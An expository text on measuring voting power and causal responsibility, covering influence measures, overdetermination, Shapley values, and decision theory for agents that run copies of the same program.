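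### Like-minded judges as a bloc

Scalia's D is 0.5 whether he and Thomas share views or all three judges vote independently. Many people would say that he is stronger with an ally on the court. Bovens and Beisbart accept this as a reasonable sense of influence and define a second measure for it, D*, which is a judge's D divided by the sum of all three judges' D values. With independent votes, each judge has a D* of 1/3. When Scalia and Thomas share views and agree 90% of the time, each has a D* of 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.45 and Ginsburg has 0.09. If they always agreed, each would have 0.5 and Ginsburg would have 0.

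Scalia's D* rises here only because Ginsburg's D falls from 0.5 to 0.1; his own vote makes as much difference as before. Because D* is a share of a total, it can also fall without any change in what a judge can do. Thomas's D is 0.5 in both stories, but if Scalia leads him, the total rises to 1.5 and Thomas's D* drops from 0.45 to 0.33. If all five voters in Wilmers' example read the same report, the total is 0 and D* is undefined.

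Success explains the intuition better. Scalia gets the result he voted for 75% of the time on a court of independent judges, and 95% of the time when Thomas shares his views. Two votes out of three are a majority, so the two men could decide any case together, no matter how often they agree. Having an ally makes Scalia more likely to get the result he wants, but it doesn't make his vote matter more.

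### Is leading a colleague a kind of voting power?

A second objection, in line with Kaniovski's definition of voting power, is that D mixes the power someone has from her vote with her power to persuade colleagues.

Bovens and Beisbart reply that "in virtue of her vote" is ambiguous. The phrase may refer to the event of casting a vote, which colleagues can see and react to. Their reactions are then effects of the vote, so there is no reason to leave them out. The phrase may also refer to the vote as an entry in the final tally. On that reading, they accept that no vote in Wilmers' example has any influence, but they think it odd to say that no voter has any influence.

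They also consider the case in which people vote privately, so that colleagues react to what a judge says she will do rather than to her vote. One could then measure the influence of her intention. Suppose that Scalia tells Thomas over lunch how he plans to vote, and both then vote in secret. Changing only Scalia's ballot would not change Thomas's, so the D of the ballot is 0.5. Changing Scalia's intention before lunch would change both ballots, so the D of the intention is 0.9. They concede more with this reply than they seem to, because as far as the ballots are concerned, the story in which Scalia leads has become one in which his intention is a common cause of both.

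Both figures are correct, but for different questions, so anyone who reports a D-value needs to say what they are switching. Of Scalia's 0.9, 0.5 comes from his own ballot and 0.4 from his influence on Thomas's vote. The two parts can be reported separately to distinguish voting power from persuasion.

### What the votes leave open

The most serious difficulty is that both stories predict exactly the same votes, as does a third in which Thomas leads Scalia. Bovens and Beisbart acknowledge that a set of probabilities is generally compatible with a class of causal models, and say it may be possible to find limits on D within that class.

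Scalia's D is 0.5 for his own ballot plus half the amount by which his yes vote raises the probability of Thomas's. Out of 100 proposals, Scalia voted yes on 50, and Thomas voted yes on 45 of those and 5 of the others. If Scalia had voted yes on all 100, Thomas might have voted yes on anywhere from none to all of the 50 that Scalia actually opposed, for a total of 45 to 95. If Scalia had always voted no, Thomas's total would be between 5 and 55. The effect on Thomas therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and Scalia's D between 0.45 and 0.95. These limits allow for any mixture of influence and shared causes between the two men, but assume that neither has any effect on Ginsburg. The same limits apply to Thomas, so the votes alone are not enough to tell which of them has more influence.

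Bovens and Beisbart suggest two sources of further information, one of which is timing. They write that the causal direction is clear if Thomas always votes after Scalia. That order rules out the story in which Thomas leads, and it fixes Thomas's D at 0.5. But Scalia's D could still be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, because two judges with the same views may vote one after the other without either affecting the other.

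The other source is an experiment in which someone toggles Scalia's vote to see whether Thomas follows. Thomas should agree with about 90% of the toggled votes if Scalia leads, and about half if he does not. Twenty toggled votes would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, since the expected number of agreements would be about 18 in the first and 10 in the second. A result near one half would settle Scalia's D at 0.5, but finding out whether the judges share views or Thomas leads would take a second experiment on Thomas's vote. No real court would allow either experiment, and Thomas might stop following Scalia if he noticed him voting at random.

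Even when we know that Scalia leads, his influence on a particular occasion may remain uncertain. Beisbart and Bovens analyse three voters with the same pattern of votes as the judges. In their analysis, a follower can respond to the leader in four ways: copy him, do the opposite, always vote yes or always vote no. Different mixtures produce the same 90% agreement:

| Follower's response | First mixture | Second mixture |
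|---|---|---|
| Copies the leader | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Does the opposite | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Always votes yes | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always votes no | 0.05 | 0 |

Over many votes, switching the leader's vote changes the result equally often under both mixtures. If the follower copies the leader, the switch always changes the result. If the follower does the opposite, their votes cancel out and the third voter decides, so the switch never changes the result. If the follower's vote is fixed, the switch changes the result half the time. In the first mixture, copying contributes 0.85 and fixed votes contribute 0.05, for a total of 0.9. The total for the second mixture is also 0.9.

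Suppose we know that all three voted no on one bill. The follower must then have been copying the leader or bound to vote no. The probability that the leader could have changed the result is 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94 under the first mixture and 1 under the second. The difference is small in this example, but we cannot remove it by observing the votes or learning who leads.

### Counting the colleagues a voter would need

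Beisbart's group measures avoid the problem because they need no causal information. Machover had suggested in *Discussion topic* that the usual concept of power might be too individualistic, and Beisbart followed up on this suggestion. An early draft by Beisbart motivates the idea with a voter who knows how the others will vote, dislikes the likely result, and asks how many of them she would have to convince.

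A group of voters is critical in a given division if its members could together change the result. A voter's rank in that division is the size of the smallest critical group that includes her. She has rank 1 if she is decisive alone, rank 2 if she needs one partner, and so on. Her power of each rank is the probability that she has that rank, so her powers across all ranks add up to 1.

One voter has more power overall than another if she is at least as likely to be able to change the result alone, with at most one partner, and so on for every group size, and more likely for at least one size. This comparison can rank voters who are equally likely to be decisive. Beisbart gives an example with five voters arranged from least to most liberal, much like the five senators who vote purely on conviction. Senators 1 and 2 were each decisive on one bill in four. With at most one partner, Senator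 2 could change the result on every bill, but Senator 1 could do so on only three in four. Senator 2 therefore has more power overall, which makes sense for someone nearer the middle.

Beisbart considers the objection that some groups will never form. For instance, two voters who always take opposite sides would never combine to change a result. He answers that this confuses having power with exercising it, since the two have the opportunity to vote together even if they never do. He gives a similar reply to the complaint that some partners are easier to recruit than others. His measure leaves out such difficulties, just as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure ignores the pressure on a lone dissenter.

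These replies are consistent, but under them D no longer captures what it was meant to capture. On the three-judge court, Scalia and Thomas each have rank 1 half the time and rank 2 half the time, while Ginsburg has rank 1 on 10% of proposals and rank 2 on 90%. These figures are the same whether Scalia leads Thomas or the two share views. If Scalia leads, he recruits Thomas nine times in ten without trying, but the measure treats Thomas like any other partner.

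A voter with no power at rank 1 can still have power at higher ranks. If Scalia is a dictator, Ginsburg's vote can never matter, but she and Scalia as a pair can always change the result, so her power of rank 2 is 1. Beisbart notes that under his definition nobody can be a dummy at rank 2. He considers a stricter version that counts a group only if it would stop being critical without the voter, which would give Ginsburg 0 at every rank. He rejects it because the answer then depends on how the voter herself has voted. Suppose five people vote by majority rule, and one of a voter's four colleagues has voted yes and the other three no. If she voted no, she is an essential member of a pair that could pass the bill by switching. If she voted yes, one colleague could pass it by switching alone, so she is not essential. Beisbart wants to measure the opportunities that other people's votes leave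 open to her, which should not depend on her own vote.

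## A single vote that passes with votes to spare

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and all five members vote for a motion. Three votes would have been enough, so the motion would still have passed if any one member had voted against it. No single vote was decisive, yet the motion passed only because people voted for it.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that the causes of an outcome are together more than enough to produce it. The simplest counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without one agent's contribution, fails in such cases. Applying this test to each agent in turn is called leave-one-out scoring, and here it gives all five members a score of 0.

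### Why the zeros are harmless in an average

A member's leave-one-out scores average 0.375 over all the ways five independent members can vote, and this average is her Penrose–Banzhaf power. It correctly includes her score of 0 for the 5–0 division, and giving her some credit there would overstate the effect of her vote.

On a single occasion, there are no other divisions to offset the zero. Each of the five zeros correctly measures the effect of one member switching alone, but together they don't show that nobody contributed. The motion would have failed if three members had switched together, which testing each member separately cannot detect.

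### Counting the votes that would have to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, keep the counterfactual test but allow the observer to change some of the other votes first. Let k be the smallest number of other votes that must change before this one becomes decisive. The voter's degree of responsibility for the result is then:

1 / (k + 1)

In the 5–0 division, two other members must switch to produce a 3–2 division, where every yes vote is decisive. So k is 2 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In an election won 11–0, each voter's degree is 1/6. If the election is won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1 and each of the five losing voters has a degree of 0.

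The exact formula is a matter of choice. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, acknowledges that the definition is naive and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes fit our intuitions better, which would give the five members 1/4 each. He cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly this way, and later evidence that they also consider how many different changes would make the act decisive.

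Chockler and Halpern need a further condition for cases where one potential cause takes effect before another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Each throw would have been decisive without the other, so without the further condition both would count as causes. To exclude Billy's, they add to the model whether each rock hit the bottle. His throw must then be enough to break the bottle even if his rock misses, as it actually did, and it is not. The five votes don't need this condition because none takes effect before the others.

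Degrees of responsibility are not suited to averaging. Chockler and Halpern call the expected degree, given what the agent knew before acting, the degree of blame. For a committee member who votes yes and knows nothing about her four colleagues, it is:

6/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/3 ≈ 0.52

The three terms cover motions that pass with three, four and five votes. The result is well above 0.375, the real effect of her vote on the probability of passing. It may be a reasonable measure of blame, but it overstates her influence.

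### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Lawyers use a different test, since courts often face harms that several people caused at once. Under it, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the 5–0 vote, any three yes votes are enough to pass, but two are not, so each vote in a set of three is necessary to that set. Every member's vote belongs to such a set, so all five votes are causes.

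Matthew Braham, who studied the link between power and causation in *Social Power and Social Causation* (2008), brought this test to the analysis of voting. By itself it gives only a yes or a no. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, turn it into a number. They list every group of actual yes voters that could have passed the motion by itself, and find the proportion of these groups that would have failed without the member in question. Among the five there are ten such groups of three, five of four and one of five, for a total of 16. A given member is essential to the six groups of three that include her, so her score is 6/16 = 0.375. (This matches her average probability of being decisive because exactly half of all possible divisions pass under this rule. For a 4–1 division her score would be 3/5.)

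The list leaves out anyone who voted no, which Felsenthal and Machover justify by analogy to a poisoning. If someone dies after eating poisoned mushrooms and drinking harmless wine, the wine is not a cause of death just because it would have been fatal if it had been poisoned too. Similarly, a yes vote should get no credit for what it could have done with the help of someone who actually voted no. They add that counting such help can give a member whose vote was decisive a lower score than one whose vote was not.

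In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) count the same groups but divide by the total count for all members, so that the scores add up to 1. Each of the five then gets 6/30 = 1/5. Felsenthal and Machover object that these shares don't show how much each member did. Suppose three people unanimously approve a motion. Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives each person 1 if the rule required unanimity, since any of them could have stopped the motion, and 1/2 if a majority was enough, but each person's share is 1/3 in both cases.

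### Averaging over orders of joining

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also divides a joint result into shares. It imagines the agents joining one at a time and credits each with the difference made on arrival. Since the order is arbitrary, it averages over all possible orders. For agent i in a group of n:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of other agents. |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is what they would achieve by themselves. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the difference i makes to what they achieve.

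In the 5–0 division, only the third member to arrive makes a difference, because she turns two votes into three. Each member comes third in 24 of the 120 orders, so each gets 1/5.

The same calculation, applied to a voting rule instead of a particular result, gives the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power. It is appealing because it is the only formula that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, agents with interchangeable roles get equal shares, an agent who never adds anything gets 0, and the share for two tasks combined is the sum of the shares for each. Braham and van Hees doubt that the last condition suits causation, since combining two situations can create a different pattern of causes.

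The measures can be compared for a member who voted yes. Here the Shapley value divides credit among the yes voters only:

| Measure | Passed 3–2 | Passed 4–1 | Passed 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 1 | 3/5 | 3/8 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

All the repairs give less credit as the number of spare votes rises, but the credit never drops to 0. In Wilmers' example, five voters never divide three to two, so leave-one-out scoring never gives anyone credit. The other measures credit everyone who voted yes whenever a motion passes.

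That credit does not show who influenced whom. Felsenthal and Machover deliberately leave out all relations among the voters, and the two kinds of share in the table also use only the voting rule and the votes. If four members always copy the fifth, all five still get the same score on these measures. Billy would also get as much credit as Suzy if the measures used only which throws could break the bottle. Degree of responsibility can separate the leader from the followers if the causal model includes the copying. If the leader had voted no, the others would have copied her and the motion would have failed, so her degree is 1, while each follower's is lower.

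### One heavy voter and four light ones

The repairs all give the five equal members equal scores. Braham and van Hees give an example where the members are unequal. One heavy voter has three votes, four light voters have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. The heavy voter can pass it alone, and so can any three light voters together. All five vote yes, so again no voter could change the result by switching.

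| Measure | Heavy voter | Each light voter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of sets with no spare member | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 |
| Braham and van Hees | 11/23 ≈ 0.48 | 3/23 ≈ 0.13 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 11/21 ≈ 0.52 | 3/21 ≈ 0.14 |
| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Every voter has the same degree of responsibility. The heavy voter becomes decisive if two light voters switch, and a light voter becomes decisive if the heavy voter and one other light voter switch, so k is 2 for all of them.

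The third row counts only sufficient sets in which every member is necessary, as lawyers usually do. The heavy voter belongs to one such set, which contains only him, and each light voter belongs to three, so the heavy voter ranks last. Braham and van Hees reject that result because he can do anything a light voter can do, and can also pass the motion alone.

They therefore count every sufficient set that would fail without the voter, even if it includes other members who are not needed. The heavy voter is essential to 11 of these sets: his vote alone, with any one light vote, or with any two. Each light voter is still essential to only three. The heavy voter now ranks first, but ten of his 11 sets only add unneeded votes to his own, which was already enough. Braham and van Hees treat these sets as distinct events, which is defensible, but the size of his lead depends on that choice.

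The scores can also depend on what counts as a single change. Halpern imagines two voters who control blocs of eight and three votes and both back the winner. If blocs cannot be split, the voter with three votes can never affect the outcome, so her degree of responsibility is 0. If blocs can be split, it is 1/2, because she becomes decisive when the other voter splits his votes four and four. Halpern notes that it would still be 1/2 if she had one vote and the other voter had a thousand.

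Such disagreements lead some philosophers to doubt that there is a single quantity to measure. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that one event either is or is not a cause of another, and that only other features of the situation come in degrees. If two people pour toxic liquid into a lake and most of one person's share evaporates, we can blame the other more because he caused more pollution, without adding that he was more of a cause. Demirtas (2022) argues the opposite in *Causation comes in degrees*, pointing out that people commonly ask which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river.

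The lake example doesn't transfer directly to a vote, since a motion either passes or fails and no member can cause more of its passing. But the argument of Baron and colleagues fits the heavy voter. The number of switches that would make a vote decisive and the proportion of sets that need that vote are both real features of the division. Calling either one *the* degree of causation adds no information, and it makes people who are addressing different questions seem to disagree.

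### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected what he called the "share-of-the-total" view, that each person who helps produce a benefit is responsible for a fraction of it. He held that people should judge an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives.

Philosophy Now presents two of his imaginary rescues. In the first, others will save a hundred people whether or not you help. If you join as one of five rescuers, your equal share is 20 lives, but you have saved nobody who would otherwise have died. You would do better to go elsewhere and save even one person who has no other rescuer.

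In the second case, you and three other rescuers can save a hundred people, but only if all four of you take part. You could instead save fifty others on your own. Your share of the joint rescue would be 25, so leaving is better on the share-of-the-total view. But staying saves fifty more lives, because a hundred people die if you leave and fifty die if you stay.

Each of the four rescuers makes a difference of a hundred lives to the joint rescue, so their individual differences add up to 400. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends such totals with the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges to one. The speaker and both judges who voted for her were each necessary for the win, so three people can claim full credit for one victory. These claims are consistent because each compares the actual result with a different alternative.

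Parfit's argument is decisive against equal shares as a guide to action. It is weaker against the Shapley value, which need not divide credit for a rescue equally if v includes what each person could do alone. In the second mission, you can save fifty people alone, and the others can save nobody without you. If you arrive last, you raise the total from 0 to 100, and if you arrive earlier you add 50. Your Shapley value is therefore 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 50 = 62.5. This is more than the fifty you would save by leaving, so the comparison now favours the joint rescue.

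Parfit adds that, in overdetermined cases, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. If the committee's 5–0 motion was harmful, then on this view we can criticise all five votes without assigning a fraction of the harm to any of them.

### Donors who need each other

The same dispute arises among charity donors who want to know how much good their money did. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that leave-one-out scoring is misleading when several people contribute, and that Shapley values do better.

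Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A project produces 15 units of benefit if both fund it and nothing otherwise. Each donor could instead spend the money on something that produces 10 units without help. If both fund the project, leave-one-out scoring credits each with 15 units, which looks better than 10. But together they produce only 15 units, while giving separately would have produced 20. The Shapley value credits each with 7.5 units, which correctly makes giving separately look better.

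One reply is that the answer changes once the other donor has paid, because your $1,000 would then complete the project and add 15 units, compared with 10 if you gave it elsewhere. A donor who still compared 7.5 with 10 would choose the worse option.

Overdetermination produces the opposite error. Suppose one charity could save three lives with $5,000 and has no use for more, but another donor is 99.9% certain to give it that amount anyway. A second charity could save one life with your $5,000 and has no other donor. Because either donor could fund the first charity alone, a simple Shapley calculation credits you with 1.5 lives for funding it. But your donation there would save only 0.003 additional lives in expectation, compared with one life at the second charity.

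Both errors come from treating another person's choice as open when it is already made or almost certain. A compromise is to treat such choices as fixed and divide credit only among people whose choices are still open. If only one donor's choice is open, that donor's Shapley value equals their leave-one-out score. Donors who can decide together can act as a single agent and compare 15 units with 20, without dividing credit.

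Shapley values are better suited to allocating credit afterwards. Dividing a prize or fine of fixed size requires shares that add up to the whole, and Felsenthal and Machover accept relative shares for that purpose. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values "indisputably correct" for cooperation and warns that careless counterfactual reasoning leads donors to overcount their contribution. The example of the two charities shows that "indisputably correct" is too strong when choosing where to give.

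They warn that such shares can give odd results. Suppose seven firms dump 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 tonnes of a toxin into a river, and 11 tonnes are enough to kill the fish. If each firm pays in proportion to the number of groups of firms that dump enough to kill the fish but would not without it, the largest pays 47.8% of the fine. If it then takes over one of the smallest firms and dumps that firm's tonne too, it pays only 47.2%. Under the Shapley value, its payment rises from 52.4% to 53.3%, but this is still less than the 54.8% the two firms paid together before the takeover.

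Braham and van Hees avoid this by treating each tonne as a separate contributor and adding up the shares of each firm's tonnes. The largest firm then pays 6/16 of the fine before the takeover and 7/16 after it. But every tonne plays the same part, so each firm pays in proportion to what it dumped, and a court could calculate the same fines from the amounts dumped alone.

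## Agents that run the same program

To divide the credit for a vote, we have to know how many agents took part. If three members of a committee are instances (running copies) of one program, we could count three agents or only one. Instances that receive the same input and work without faults always give the same output. The common cause of their agreement is the decision procedure itself, rather than a signal or a political outlook that affects how each of them decides.

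### Three instances on a committee of five

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Three members are instances of one program, which votes yes on half of all motions, and the other two toss coins. The three instances always vote together and form a majority, so a motion passes exactly when the program votes yes. Each instance therefore has a correlational score of 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose a fault in one machine reverses one instance's vote without changing the other votes. If the program's output was yes, two instances still vote yes, and the motion fails only if both coin-tossers vote no. The same reasoning applies if the output was no, so the fault changes the result with probability 1/4. If all five members voted independently, this probability would be 3/8.

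An engineer could instead edit the program before installing it on the three machines, so that it outputs "no" where it would have output "yes". This always changes all three votes and the result.

| What changes | Probability that the result changes |
|---|---|
| One coin-tosser's vote | 0 |
| One instance's vote | 1/4 |
| Two instances' votes | 3/4 |
| The program's output | 1 |

Bovens and Beisbart's D is therefore 1/4 for each instance. As with the like-minded judges, having allies does not make an instance's vote matter more. Here, the vote matters less than an independent member's would.

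People disagree on whether the instance's decision about how to vote makes a difference to one vote or to three. Nobody disputes the figures above, or that the engineer influences all three votes.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Philosophers usually discuss this question through a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the one that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe, an agent and her exact psychological copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each wants money only for herself. The agent's payoffs are:

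| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Three theories of rational choice give different accounts of what depends on her decision. All three tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected payoff, but they calculate it differently:

Evidential decision theory (EDT): E(payoff | act)

Causal decision theory (CDT): E(payoff | do(act))

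Functional decision theory (FDT): E(payoff | do(program outputs act))

Under EDT, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that she had cooperated. She would expect her copy to have cooperated too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

Under CDT, she compares her options by varying only her own act and what it causes. Her copy is in another room, so the probability p that it cooperates is the same whichever option she chooses. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more for any value of p. She therefore defects, her copy does the same, and each gets $1,000.

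Under FDT, she changes the output of the procedure that both of them are running, so her copy's act changes with hers and the payoffs are again $1,000,000 and $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a form of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and causation is logical instead of physical. Her copy's policy therefore counts as a consequence of her own.

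These calculations match the measures of influence in the committee. Conditioning on one instance's vote gives 1, setting that vote from outside gives 1/4, and setting the program's output gives 1. EDT and FDT agree on copies, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that add the same two numbers. Their answers match because both depend on the same sum. If both calculators are pink, the matching colour is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were a different colour.

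### Whether an agent influences her copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent has a kind of control over an exact copy of herself, even one light-years away. She can put a drawing on her copy's whiteboard by making the same drawing on her own, and this always works even though no signal could cross the distance in time. She can't make the two boards differ, however much she would gain by it. Likewise, if the two play a prisoner's dilemma, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so an agent who includes those two outcomes in her calculation is comparing payoffs she could never receive.

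Causal theorists reply that her act is evidence of what her copy does but has no effect on it, as with B's press in the lamp example. They are not troubled that cooperators end up richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists the dilemma with a copy among the standard examples of situations where it would be better to be irrational.

Much of this debate concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed to have the same structure. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to cooperating, taking both boxes to defecting, and the predictor's model of the agent to the copy.

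Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives two arguments for taking both boxes. One is that the choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever it contains. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this argument assumes the point at issue, because it holds the prediction fixed while the act changes.

The other argument is based on what the agent would do if she were better informed. If she knew what was in the closed box, she would take both boxes whatever it contained, so she should take both now. This argument is weaker when the agent has an exact copy. If she learns what her copy did, she has an input that the copy never had, and she may act differently with it than they both do without it.

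Stern's *The Chances of Choices* examines another defence of the causal view, based on work by Meek and Glymour. This defence treats a genuine choice as an intervention, so earlier causes do not determine it. Such a choice is normally uncorrelated with anything it does not affect, so even a follower of EDT would see no connection between her choice and her copy's, and would defect. Stern accepts that someone who faces a reliable predictor has no reason to believe she is intervening. Defenders of the view then have to say that she is probably not making a genuine choice, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices.

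Stern finds gaps in the original argument and repairs them by adding that all options must be equally likely just before a genuine choice. An instance of a deterministic program cannot meet this condition, because the program and its input already determine the output, so on this view it never makes a genuine choice. The figure of 1/4 is still correct, but it describes what would happen if something outside the program reversed one vote.

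Kment's own theory depends on whether earlier facts settle the act. He argues for it with a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. An agent who is certain of determinism must raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would keep it down:

| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not inevitable |
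|---|---|---|
| **Raises her arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keeps it down** | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot affect the past, and raising her arm pays $9 more in either column, so she raises it if she follows CDT. But if she raises it, keeping it down was not inevitable, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, she wins $1. Kment concludes that an agent should assess her options by EDT assuming that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and by CDT assuming that they do not, then average the two assessments, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. Under this rule, an instance that was certain its program and input determined its output would take its copies' acts into account.

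The bet is strong evidence that a rational choice cannot always ignore facts the agent does not cause, but weaker evidence that she influences those facts. Keeping her arm down wins the bet without changing yesterday's state of the world. Carlsmith's argument has the same limit, because an agent can have good reason to act as if she controlled her copy even if, strictly speaking, the program controls both of them.

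### A correlation that begins outside the choice

If correlation with another agent's acts always counted as influence, B would have influence over the lamp. Philosophers test this idea with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

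Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 89.2% of smokers get cancer, compared with 10.8% of non-smokers. Smoking has a correlational score of 0.784 for cancer but no influence on it. An agent who applied EDT directly to these figures would give up smoking, although this would not protect her. An agent who followed CDT or FDT would smoke, because neither her act nor the output of her decision procedure affects whether she has the lesion.

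The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by pointing out that the agent may already know something that removes the correlation. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains this "tickle defence" using a gene in place of the lesion. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, anyone who feels the urge already has the evidence of the gene that smoking would provide. Among people who feel it, those who smoke are no more likely to get cancer than those who resist. Taking the urge into account is the same adjustment for a common cause that removed B's score in the lamp example.

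The defence does not work as easily for copies. An agent may know all her desires and evidence, and even the text of her program, without yet having worked out what it outputs. When she works it out, she also learns what her copy does. This is new evidence about her copy unless she could already tell from her earlier feelings how she would choose. Stern notes a similar limit in Newcomb's problem, where the defence fails if the prediction reflects both the agent's inclination and whether she follows through on it.

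Yudkowsky offers a test that causal theorists can accept. Suppose that a follower of CDT can bind herself to leave the $1,000 behind before the predictor examines her. She would, because this would cause the predictor to fill the closed box. She would also bind herself to cooperate just before someone copied her, provided that the copy would be bound too. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer developed, because it would not make her safer. So by ordinary causal standards, an early change to the decision procedure affects the copy but not the lesion.

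The smoking lesion problem is not an ideal test. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone in the population followed EDT and refrained from smoking, smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the problem to work, the agent has to belong to a population that decides differently from her, and she can't know this or her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

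### A letter about termites

A blackmail problem that Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein shows that a correlation can run through the agent's choice without reflecting influence, contrary to what the comparison between copies and lesions suggests.

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

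Given that the letter has come, the house is free of termites if and only if she pays. This perfect correlation depends on her choice, because the predictor decides whether to send the letter based on what she would do. A follower of EDT therefore pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence does not help, since she would pay even if she knew everything about her own mind.

Paying does not protect the house. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, both among owners who would pay and among those who would refuse. Owners who would pay receive the letter only when they have no termites, and owners who would refuse receive it only when they do. An owner's disposition and the state of her house both influence whether the letter comes, so the two are correlated among owners who receive it. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay.

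The outcome must change when the output of the decision procedure changes, not merely correlate with the choice. A copy's act meets this condition, but cancer and termites do not.

### Near-copies

Agents rarely have exact copies. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, points out that two agents can act alike in a simple game without having identical minds, as long as they share the part that makes the decision. Two strangers may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, but if each drew a picture to make a child laugh, their pictures would differ.

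*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a prisoner's dilemma between agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. If one agent's decision procedure outputs "cooperate", the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8. Assuming defection works the same way, the procedure's influence on the other agent is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the two agents match more than 50.05% of the time.

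This calculation assumes that all of the 80% agreement comes from a shared procedure, as it would if the other agent ran the same program on a machine that reversed one output in five. But the other agent might run an unrelated program and agree only because both respond to the same news. Changing one program's output would then have no effect on the other's, so its influence would be 0. As with the judges, we cannot work out the influence from the rate of agreement alone.

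Faults also separate figures that were equal on the committee of five. Suppose that each of the three instances, independently of the others, votes against the program's output 10% of the time:

| Measure | No faults | 10% faults |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of switching one instance's vote | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Effect of changing the program's output | 1 | 0.84 |
| Correlational score of one instance | 1 | 0.78 |

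The correlational score is now lower than the program's influence because an instance's vote is no longer perfect evidence of the program's output. Switching one vote has slightly more effect than before because the other instances agree less often.

### Correlation in one direction

Two agents may also disagree about how closely their choices are linked. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, measures one agent's perceived influence on another by a difference of conditional probabilities:

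d(B|A) = P(B does the matching act | A does it) − P(B does the matching act | A does not)

This is the same difference that Dahl used for power, except that it comes from A's own beliefs. Finnveden calls the influence "acausal" because A need not cause anything B does.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice sees herself as having an influence of 0.5 on Bob and 0 on Carol. Bob sees his as 0.5 on Carol and 0 on Alice, and Carol sees hers as 0.5 on Alice and 0 on Bob. If Alice sends money to Bob, the matching act for Bob is to send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, who sees herself as influencing Alice, the matching act for Bob is to send money to Alice. Alice's expected gain is then 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Finnveden concludes that a follower of EDT has reason to benefit agents who see themselves as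 influencing her, even if she has no influence on them.

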